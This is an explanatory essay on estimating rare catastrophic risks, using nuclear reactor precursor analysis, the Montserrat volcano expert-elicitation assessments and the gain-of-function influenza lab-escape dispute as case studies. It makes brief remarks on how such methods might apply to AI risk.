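Suppose that the grid fails at the hypothetical plant with two backup generators, and one generator does not start. The other has a 1 in 15 chance of failing too, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the crew restores power too late, so the event has a 1 in 150 chance of ending in a meltdown. The tree predicts about four such events in 1,000 reactor-years. If ten occur in that time, their probabilities add up to 10/150, which gives a rate of one meltdown per 15,000 reactor-years from this kind of event alone. The calculation requires a model of which safeguards remained and how often they fail, and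 nobody yet has one for AI incidents.

The most serious early precursor was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. It burned through cables of safety systems that were supposed to be separate, and after five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the pressure low enough for most of the pumps to work. They repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's team had not found fire to be an important trigger in their analysis. In an appendix to the final report, they estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. If that was right, this one event in some 300 reactor-years corresponds to a core-melt rate of about 1 in 90,000 per reactor-year, almost a quarter of the total rate estimated in the study.

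Lewis and colleagues objected that the team had treated the failure of the last four valves as random, with a 63% chance of happening earlier than it did. The valves had failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. They pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had just covered 250 miles on a full tank roughly a one in seven chance of covering 500 on the next.

They also questioned the idea of a near miss. A meteorite that lands 100 yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed anywhere else nearby. Hundreds of cars pass within a few feet of a driver on an ordinary road, but they are not near misses because their drivers are steering them. An analyst has to know which parts of an event were a matter of chance before calculating how else it might have ended.

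Precursors are most useful for finding what analysts left out. Wheatley and colleagues report that plant risk models omitted 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. If the missing events were as dangerous on average as the others, the true core damage frequency would be about 1.4 times the calculated one. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the worst omission could be far more dangerous than the average. About a quarter of the safety-related events in their worldwide database happened while the reactor was starting up, shutting down or already cold, conditions that an analysis of normal operation can easily neglect.

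The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors about 10 km to the south. One of Daini's external power lines survived, and the staff prevented a meltdown. On the official international scale of nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7, a near miss can score at most 3, however close it came to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster should score 6. They found that only the United States had published its precursor analyses, so people outside the industry could not score near misses this way for most of the world's reactors.

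### Current estimates

The international guideline for an operating plant is a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. Most American plants now have calculated frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, and designers of new reactors quote figures below 1 in a million. Wheatley and colleagues note that calculated frequencies can differ between plants by a factor of 100, partly because some plants are safer or face fewer natural hazards and partly because analysts use different methods.

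The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) gives examples of how much risk estimates depend on the methods used. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee have the same design and owner, but the first calculations rated an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, also complained that the studies assumed plants had no design faults, although owners reported hundreds every year.

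Reactors have not yet run long enough to show whether today's lower figures are right. With about 400 reactors in operation, a rate of 1 in 50,000 implies a meltdown somewhere every 125 years, while the historical rate of 1 in 6,700 implies one every 17 years. No power reactor has melted down in the roughly 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of no meltdown over that period is 88% at the lower rate and 38% at the historical one. The record since 2011 therefore favours the lower rate, but only by a little more than two to one.

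## The Montserrat eruption

Volcanologists on Montserrat, a British island in the Caribbean, could check many of their forecasts within a year, whereas reactor engineers may have to wait decades to learn whether an estimated accident rate is right. From 1997 onwards, the volcanologists met about every six months to estimate how likely the island's erupting volcano was to kill people. They had physical models of some of the dangers, such as falling ash, but no model could predict when the volcano's unstable lava would collapse or explode. For those probabilities they relied on experts, weighting each expert's opinion by how well that expert had answered test questions.

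### A volcano on a small island

The Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt in July 1995, after centuries of quiet. Its thick lava piled up over the vent in a steep mound called a dome. When part of a dome collapses, it can produce a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot rock and ash that can travel at more than 100 km per hour. In past eruptions, these flows and the hot clouds around them killed about 90% of the people in the areas they hit, according to Sparks and Aspinall in *Volcanic Activity*.

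On 25 June 1997, a collapse sent flows into an area that officials had closed, killing 19 people who had entered it. Flows and ash also devastated the capital, Plymouth. By November, only about 4,000 of the original 12,000 islanders remained.

Authorities usually respond to a dangerous volcano by clearing a wide area around it. Montserrat is 17 km long and its northern tip is 13 km from the volcano, so a generous safety margin would have left almost nowhere to live. Officials therefore needed to know how dangerous each district was. Scientists had given them probabilities in August and September 1997, but officials could not tell whether the figures meant the north was safe.

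The scientists also wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe, another Caribbean island, where experts had argued in public over whether a major eruption was coming. The authorities ordered a three-month evacuation that cost several hundred million dollars, but the major eruption never came. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, traces the use of a formal procedure on Montserrat to that experience. The University of Bristol's *Volcanic Risk Reduction* describes Aspinall's trial of the procedure at the start of the Montserrat eruption as the first formal elicitation of expert opinion during a volcanic crisis.

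In December 1997, volcanologists met in Antigua for four days to reassess the eruption. In *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998) used the meeting's conclusions to produce what they believed was the first full quantitative risk assessment of a volcano in eruption. The Ministry of Defence's *Communication RE scientific advice report* (1997) records that on 23 December British officials were still waiting for the assessment and discussing how to explain the findings to the islanders.

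### What the models could calculate

Ash fall was the best understood of the dangers. The height of an eruption column is roughly proportional to the fourth root of the rate at which material erupts, so an eruption that releases material 16 times as fast has a column about twice as high. Scientists can use the column's height and the wind to estimate how much ash will land in each place. Roofs begin to collapse under about 10 cm of ash.

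The 1998 assessment combined expert judgement with models. In one scenario, the scientists considered an explosion ten times as intense as the volcano's largest until then. Their figures imply that they judged the chance of this in the next six months to be about 1 in 850. Weather records showed that high-level winds blow towards the north or north-west, where people lived, about 10% of the time, so the chance of both together was 1/850 × 1/10, or 1 in 8,500. The scientists then used an ash model to estimate the thickness of ash in each district. They combined this with a study of the island's roofs to estimate how many houses would collapse, and arrived at about 40 deaths.

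Models of pyroclastic flows were less reliable. In 1997, a working group estimated what share of the people in each district a given flow would hit. As more collapses occurred, scientists could relate the volume of a flow to the distance it travelled, and fit a model of friction and terrain to the results. By 2002, they had concluded that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower Belham Valley, a residential area north-west of the volcano, and that one of 10 million would reach the sea. Nobody had a quantitative model of surges, the hot clouds that accompany the flows and can spill out of valleys.

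Experts also had to judge how likely a collapse was and which way it would go. The dome's growth was useful evidence for both, because most large collapses came within hours or days of a growth spurt and ran down the side that was growing. For much of 1997, large collapses came every six or seven weeks. But rain seems to have caused some of the largest collapses, including one in July 1998, when the dome was not growing.

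### From measurements to a risk of death

The scientists began with measurements of earthquakes, gas, ground tilt and dome growth. They then drew an event tree with branches ranging from a decline in activity to the most violent explosion they thought plausible. For each triggering event, they gave a most likely probability and a plausible range around it. Baxter and colleagues turned each set of figures into a smooth curve.

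A population count gave the number of people in each of five zones. For every event, the team estimated the share of people in each zone that it would hit, and allowed for warnings and shelter that might reduce the toll by up to half. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer went through the tree 10,000 times, each time drawing new values from the curves and adding up the deaths.

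The estimated chance that the volcano would kill nobody in the next six months was about 90%. The table gives the chances of various death tolls over that period, depending on where people lived.

| Where people live | At least 1 death | At least 10 | At least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.2% |
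| Everyone in the two northern zones | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

Only 134 people, about 3% of the population, were living in the exclusion zone, but moving them out would cut the chance of any death by a factor of about 25. It would do much less to prevent a disaster with 50 or more deaths, because an explosion large enough to kill that many would reach well beyond the zone.

The team also calculated the yearly risk of death for a person in each zone. The risk was 1 in 450 for someone who stayed in Salem, a town inside the exclusion zone, and 1 in 200,000 for someone in the far north. For comparison, the risk from smoking ten cigarettes a day was 1 in 200. Baxter and colleagues stressed broad labels such as "moderate" and "minimal" to the public because they did not trust the exact figures.

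Aspinall later repeated the simulation ten times with different random numbers. The death toll with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reached varied from about 90 to 165. This spread reflects only the simulation's randomness. If the experts had put the chance of an explosion ten times too low, every run would have contained the same mistake. As in the reactor studies, the comparisons are more reliable than the totals.

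On 26 December 1997, three weeks after the Antigua meeting, the largest collapse of the eruption up to then devastated the south-west of the island, the side on which the dome had been growing. Nobody died, but a similar collapse to the north would probably have done far more harm.

The estimates affected people's homes as well as their safety. In October 2002, officials evacuated the lower Belham Valley. The scientists calculated that this would reduce the risk to the population tenfold. The following July, a huge collapse went east rather than into the valley, and residents returned in August. In *Modelling risk and risking models*, Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015) point out that a line on a hazard map can determine whether a family can insure its house. They argue that scientists who help draw such lines cannot keep science fully separate from policy, and should be open about the judgements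 and assumptions behind their models.

### How the Classical Model weights experts

The scientists combined the experts' answers using the Classical Model, a method of structured expert elicitation developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. It gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. A plain average gives everyone equal weight, however poor their judgement, and an open discussion favours the loudest people.

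Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the calculation. For each question, the expert gives three values: a low one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the bands should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p*ᵢ stands for these expected shares and *s*ᵢ for the actual shares over *N* questions, the mismatch is

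2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a poor one.

Experts could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so a second score, for informativeness, measures how much more concentrated their answers are than an even spread over all the plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answers the best score on the test questions.

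Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, and the cut-off for accuracy is 0.05. The informativeness scores here are invented, and the accuracy scores follow from the formula.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Cora | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |

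Six of the ten true answers fell outside Ben's narrow ranges, when only one should have. Cora's ranges were so wide that they contained all ten.

The analyst now asks how large the next big dome collapse will be. Ana gives a 5% chance that it will exceed 10 million cubic metres, Ben 60% and Cora 25%. The pooled probability is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25%, or 10%. A plain average of the three would be 30%.

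With only ten questions, Ana's two misses and Cora's none are both close to the one miss expected of a perfectly calibrated expert, so the difference between their accuracy scores could easily be luck. Ben's failure is much harder to explain by luck. The method is better at identifying very overconfident experts than at ranking the good ones.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

Critics of the Classical Model object that analysts often score the weighted answers on the same questions they used to set the weights, which makes the method look better than it is. Cross-validation is a fairer test because the analyst sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the combined answers on the rest.

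Several teams have run such tests, and Cooke found errors in some of them. The scores that Lin and Cheng published in 2008 for 28 expert panels were very different from the original scores, and Cooke could not identify six of the panels. In a 2011 test by Flandoli and colleagues, Cooke found that the computer program chose the weights incorrectly.

Correcting the second error did not help Cooke's case on volcanoes. For a panel that had assessed Vesuvius, the testers used eight questions to set the weights and eight to score the result. Performance weights beat equal weights by 0.377 to 0.365 on the combined score for accuracy and informativeness in the faulty calculation, but lost by 0.231 to 0.380 in the corrected one. They won the only other corrected comparison, on a different subject, by 0.072 to 0.046. In both corrected comparisons, performance weights gave more informative but less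 accurate answers.

Cooke also compared methods across 33 studies since 2006. With more test questions, performance-weighted answers became more accurate, while the accuracy of equally weighted answers hardly changed. We would expect this if the weights reflect real skill, but accuracy was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

The choice of weights matters most when experts disagree widely. In an example from Aspinall, six experts estimated deaths for a Kuwaiti compensation claim after the first Gulf War, and their best guesses ran from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The United Nations commission that ruled on the claim rejected the estimate because it was "not actual data".

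Weighting experts' answers cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Another panel, which had also answered test questions, estimated that 1 in 126 people worldwide carried a virus called XMRV, with a range from nearly everyone to about 1 in 450,000. Researchers later traced the supposed infections to laboratory contamination.

### How the forecasts fared

Whether a single evacuation was necessary says little about the quality of the forecast behind it. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, therefore compared 110 of the scientists' forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which weather forecasters also use. If *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score *B* is the average of (*f* − *o*)². A perfect forecaster scores 0. The skill score compares the result with that of a baseline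 forecast:

skill = 1 − *B*/*B*(baseline).

A positive skill score means the forecaster beat the baseline. In the version Aspinall describes, the baseline forecaster gives the event's overall frequency every time. For an event that happens in 20% of periods, the baseline's Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A panel that gave 60% before every period with the event and 10% before every other period would have a Brier score of 0.04 and a skill score of 0.75.

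On Montserrat, 84 of the 110 forecasts beat the baseline. Aspinall and Wadge report that 83% of the 75 forecasts about threats to life did so, but Aspinall counts 61 successes, which is 81%. Aspinall attributes some of the 14 failures to caution about dangerous events.

This is a good record, but the baseline is weak. Aspinall and Wadge call it "uninformed", and a volcano lacks the decades of daily records that weather forecasters use to set their baselines. If the baseline were a 50% guess, anyone who gave every dangerous event a low probability would usually beat it, because most dangerous events do not happen in a given year. The test also did not compare the weighted panel with an unweighted one or with a simple statistical rule.

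The Brier score is almost useless for rare extremes. If a giant explosion has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, one expert might put it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. There is a 98% chance that no such explosion will happen in 17 years. In that case both experts will have nearly perfect scores, and the second will have the better one even though that estimate was 100 times too low.

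Aspinall and Wadge also report that by 2014 no event had surprised the scientists or been larger than those in their scenarios, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several flows had travelled far enough towards inhabited areas that they could easily have hurt people if officials had not restricted access. But Aspinall and Wadge could trace few if any of the officials' decisions directly to the panel's advice, so they could not say how many lives the probabilities saved.

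Forecasts of how long the eruption would last are harder to score, because the result depends on what counts as an eruption. In 1997, the scientists expected it to continue for a few more years and thought it unlikely to last more than 15 to 20 years. In 2004, Sparks and Aspinall used the lengths of 137 similar eruptions to estimate a 50% chance that it would last 20 years or more. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, dates the end of the fifth phase of lava growth to February 2010, less than 15 years after the eruption began. But the scientists' 27th assessment, reported in Discover MNI's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee*, found that the volcano was still releasing gas and the ground was still swelling.

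### An explosion 100 times more intense

At the Antigua meeting in 1997, the scientists also had to estimate the probability of an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far, with 250 times as much material. Geologists had found no sign that the volcano had produced anything like it in about 30,000 years. This is strong evidence only against rates above 1 in 10,000 per year, by the rule for empty records. Worldwide, about 1,500 volcanoes together produce one eruption of this size every 25 years, or an average of one per volcano every 37,500 years.

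Many of the scientists thought Soufrière Hills was less likely than the average volcano to explode on this scale. It was fairly small, and its magma was flowing freely to the surface. The magma was 60–70% crystals, whereas the magma in very large explosions usually contains far fewer. But dome eruptions can turn violent late on. In 1993, nine years after a dome appeared at Lascar in Chile, the volcano had an explosion more than ten times as intense as Montserrat's largest.

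The experts considered both the worldwide frequency of such explosions and the character of this volcano. They declined to call the explosion impossible, because any volcano's first very big eruption has no precedent in its record. They started from the worldwide frequency, but how far to adjust it was a matter of opinion. Whether they divided it by ten or by 1,000, the result would have implied that such an explosion would almost certainly not occur in the following decades.

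Smaller but still rare explosions made a large difference to the estimated death toll. Baxter and colleagues listed the scenarios that could kill five or more people, with the probability of each and the number of deaths expected if it occurred. Multiplying the two figures for each scenario shows that about 40% of the expected deaths came from scenarios with a probability of 1 in 500 or less. Scientists could test the forecasts of common dome collapses within a few years, but not the estimates for these rare scenarios.

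### Why Montserrat suited the method

The scientists were forecasting the course of an eruption that was already under way and that they could watch closely. Four days before the fatal collapse of June 1997, for example, instruments recorded renewed earthquakes and an abrupt change in the tilt of the ground. Such patterns were useful, although nobody fully understood their causes and they often lasted only a few days or weeks.

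The experts could also use data from other volcanoes. They knew that 167 past dome eruptions had lasted five years on average, so anyone who gave a very different estimate of how long this one would last had to explain why Montserrat was unusual.

Frequent meetings limited the damage from mistakes. The scientists usually forecast no more than a year ahead, and treated an assessment as out of date as soon as the volcano's behaviour changed significantly. They kept the same basic method from 1997 onwards so that officials could compare one assessment with the next. Between meetings, staff at the island's volcano observatory watched for immediate danger, so public safety never depended on the six-monthly probabilities alone.

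Test questions are most informative when they resemble the real questions. Analysts can test volcanologists on past eruptions with known outcomes, but a panel on AI loss of control would have to answer test questions about another subject. Even when the test questions are a close match, experts may give narrower ranges for the real ones, which Aspinall lists as an unresolved problem. Good test scores would then be little evidence of the quality of the forecasts that officials use.

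## Research on enhanced pathogens

In 2014 and 2015, scientists arguing about the safety of influenza experiments estimated how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic. Both sides accepted the same chain of events and used the same accident reports, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. Unlike Montserrat's volcanologists, who could soon compare many of their forecasts with what the volcano did, these scientists could not check their estimates against outcomes.

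The experiments were a kind of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They hope to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. The dispute was mainly about bird flu viruses that a few laboratories had adapted to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

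### From an infected worker to a pandemic

A laboratory accident would lead to mass deaths in four steps. A worker catches the virus, carries it into the community, and infects others until nobody can stop the spread, and some of the people who catch it die. The second and third steps are often combined, so that

expected deaths = P(infection) × P(wide spread, given an infection) × deaths in a pandemic.

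*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It takes its infection rate from American reports of accidents with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. Between 2004 and 2010, workers caught four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The registered laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

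One simulation had put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 10–20%, and simpler models gave estimates from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the 0.2% annual chance of an infection in each laboratory by 5% and by 60% gives 0.01% and 0.12%. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore estimated that each laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the roughly 7 billion people then alive, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The higher death rate was close to that among people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu. They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and that the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The figure of 2 million seems to be a slip, since 1% of 24% of 7 billion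 is about 17 million, and only a number of that size gives an expected toll of about 2,000.

They called the calculation illustrative and listed ways it could be wrong. The estimate might be too high because most of these experiments were done in laboratories with extra protection, or because a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. It might be too low because the four infections came only from level 3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also included levels 2 and 4. The number of level 3 laboratories was not public.

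### Fouchier's extra factors

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had led one of the experiments that started the controversy. When Lipsitch presented the estimates at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense", as Rozell recounts in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015). A month later, Fouchier published numbers of his own in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015).

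Fouchier used the same accident reports but calculated the infection rate per person instead of per laboratory. About 10,000 people a year had access to the registered laboratories, for a total of 70,000 person-years. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier took the rate of viral infections to be less than one per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced this rate for each safeguard in the Rotterdam laboratory, where ten people had access, and estimated less than one infection in a million years and less than one infection that spread to others in 33 billion years.

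The table breaks down the difference between this estimate and the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one infection in the record, instead of four | 4 | No reported infection was viral |
| Ten people with access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Size of the Rotterdam team |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
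| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | 65% protection in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% protection in earlier studies |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The eight factors multiply to about 40 million. Some are small and well supported, but the three marked as assumptions together account for a factor of 2,000. Errors can compound in this way in any long product, including estimates of AI risk that multiply several judgements.

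### Which laboratories are comparable?

Fouchier argued that virologists work differently from bacteriologists, so bacterial infections are weak evidence of the risk from a virus. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that they knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents. They also objected that Fouchier had removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the bacteriology laboratories in the 2,044 laboratory-years, which makes the rate look lower than it is.

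Fouchier also set the upper limit on the probability too low for a record with no events. He used 1/2,044, but the usual rule gives 3/2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is almost as high as the 0.2% he was disputing. Counting only level 3 virology laboratories would leave fewer years of observation and raise the limit further.

Viruses had infected laboratory workers in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories, in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 may also have escaped from a laboratory. It was probably a virus that had been frozen since the 1950s, and CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a commentary by critics of the research, calls a laboratory accident the most likely explanation.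 Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that laboratories then had much weaker containment.

The choice between counting laboratories and counting people matters even more. Lipsitch and Inglesby's second source was the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time year. The select-agent reports give four infections in 70,000 person-years, or about 0.006%. The two American records differ by a factor of more than 150, probably in part because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. Fouchier thought the newer reports were a better guide to modern practice. If he had started from the older record and kept the rest of his calculation the same, his estimate would have been once in 50 million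 years instead of once in 33 billion.

The safety record of the disputed experiments was not enough to show which side was right. Fouchier pointed out that nobody had caught an infection in a decade of such studies, and that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did them. If seven laboratories each had a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, there would still be an 87% chance of no infections in ten years.

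### Do the safeguards fail separately?

Fouchier's multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave several reasons to doubt this. One is that many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% was largely the rate of infection despite such protection. Reducing it again for vaccines and drugs counts their benefit twice.

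Some accidents also bypass most of the safeguards at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of a level 3 laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it contained a dangerous flu virus. The sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in the first laboratory do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

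Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In the simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used, 5–15% of escapes went undetected. Suppose that 10% do, and that when staff notice an exposure, treatment and quarantine each cut the chance of spread by a factor of 100. The remaining chance of spread is

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

Together, the two safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of 10, not 10,000. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from exposures that nobody noticed, much as shared causes dominate the failure of a reactor's backup pumps. Vaccination would still help in those cases, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess was that it makes an infected person only about 40% less infectious. For a worker with both vaccine and drugs, they estimated the reduction at a factor of five to eight.

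Estimates for a planned laboratory in Kansas had already shown how much depends on such assumptions. The US Department of Homeland Security first calculated a chance of over 70% that foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, would escape within 50 years, but later lowered the figure to 0.11%. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that a National Research Council committee rejected the new figure. The committee found the estimates of human error too optimistic and criticised how the analysts had handled dependencies.

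### A virus that has not spread among people

Nobody knew whether the altered viruses could spread among people. Fouchier argued that they probably would not spread well, because they were adapted to ferrets and spread less easily than seasonal flu even among ferrets. He also doubted that they would be very deadly, because official counts of H5N1 cases miss mild infections and no ferret had died after catching an altered virus through the air.

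Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six ferrets had caught the virus that way. None of the six died, but the true death rate could still be as high as 46%. They also noted that Fouchier had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested accounting for the probability that a strain would be deadly and contagious in people. If a quarter of strains from such experiments were, and nobody could tell which, the estimated risk should be multiplied by 25%, which would lower their range to between 0.0025% and 0.025% per laboratory-year. Doubt about whether a virus is dangerous can justify a reduction of this size, but a reduction by a factor of thousands would require strong evidence that the virus is harmless.

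The same doubt reduces the benefits of the research. Its supporters hoped to use the results to recognise dangerous viruses in nature. If three in four of the strains were harmless to people, at least three in four of the resulting warnings would be false alarms. Fouchier answered that scientists can still learn from ferret experiments how influenza spreads through the air, provided they check the findings before applying them to people.

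### Many laboratories over many years

Klotz and Sylvester estimated the risk for the whole field. They assumed that ten laboratories would do this research for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance per year that an infected worker would carry a virus out. The chance of at least one escape is then about 18%.

Most escapes would not start a pandemic. For a worst case, Klotz and Sylvester used the 2.4% annual escape rate from the first Kansas study, which gives a 91% chance of an escape in ten years. They multiplied this by 30%, the top of their range for the chance that an escape would start a pandemic, and got a 27% chance of a pandemic in ten years.

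In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (2015), Klotz tried to show that the risk was unacceptable even at Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. With 30 laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is 0.03%. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. Together, these figures give an expected toll of 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year.

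Fouchier objected that far fewer than 30 laboratories did such work; Klotz (2019) later counted at least 14. Fouchier also objected that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. With Fouchier's own figure for the chance of spread, about 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives 0.0014 deaths per laboratory per year. Because Klotz had accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument, nearly all of their remaining disagreement was about what would happen after an infection.

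Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 for extra protection was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately releasing a virus.

Fouchier had also argued that nature was a far greater danger, since natural influenza pandemics had occurred roughly every 30 years. A natural pandemic is more likely even on the critics' figures, though by a smaller margin. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, seven laboratories would have a combined 0.07% to 0.7% chance per year of starting a pandemic, compared with about 3.3% for nature. But the critics feared that a laboratory pandemic would be much deadlier than most natural ones.

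### The Gryphon assessment

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, set out how the firm should do the study and would use the results.

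Gryphon's assessment aimed to measure how risk changes when scientists work with an altered strain instead of an unmodified one, according to Casagrande's summary for the board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). The firm quantified the risk of accidents but used a partly qualitative method for theft and deliberate misuse.

Comparing the risks of two strains is useful when the accident rate is unknown, because the rate appears in both risks and cancels out. If an altered strain is twice as likely as the original to spread after an infection, and would kill five times as many people, it is ten times as dangerous to work with, whether workers catch a virus once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million. Gryphon had good reason to want such a comparison, because data on laboratory accidents were poor. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed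 To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) later called for basic research to fill this gap.

The accident rate cancels only if laboratories handle both strains under the same conditions. A laboratory that takes more care with the altered strain may have fewer accidents with it. The result also depends on which unmodified strain the analyst chooses. An altered strain could be ten times as dangerous as the virus it came from but only half as dangerous as the 1918 pandemic virus. Casagrande discussed the 1918 virus as a possible comparison at a National Academy of Sciences meeting in February 2016.

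More fundamentally, a ratio cannot show whether a risk is acceptable, because a tenfold increase from one in a billion may be tolerable, but one from 1 in 1,000 is not. Readers therefore still looked for absolute figures in Gryphon's report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) took from it an annual probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Even the lowest figure, divided equally among ten laboratories, would give each more than 60,000 times the risk that Fouchier had calculated for Rotterdam.

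The same paper then doubled the range to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries, assuming that a quarter of the research was American. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% per year. Extra factors can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and the assumed American share affects the result as much as years of accident data do.

Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on Gryphon Scientific's study of about 1,000 pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents and uses mostly Gryphon's own numbers. Before the study was finished, Rozell predicted that it would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence and how to value basic research. Rozell thought it could at least get them to use the same units, and recommended putting more effort into experiments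 that avoid dangerous strains.

The advisory board drew on the assessment when it made its final recommendations in May 2016. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board advised the government to end the pause once it had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects.

### What policy did with the numbers

Governments and scientists began restricting the research before anyone agreed on its risk. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, which they extended to about a year. The U.S. funding pause that began in 2014 lasted three years and initially affected about 18 NIH projects.

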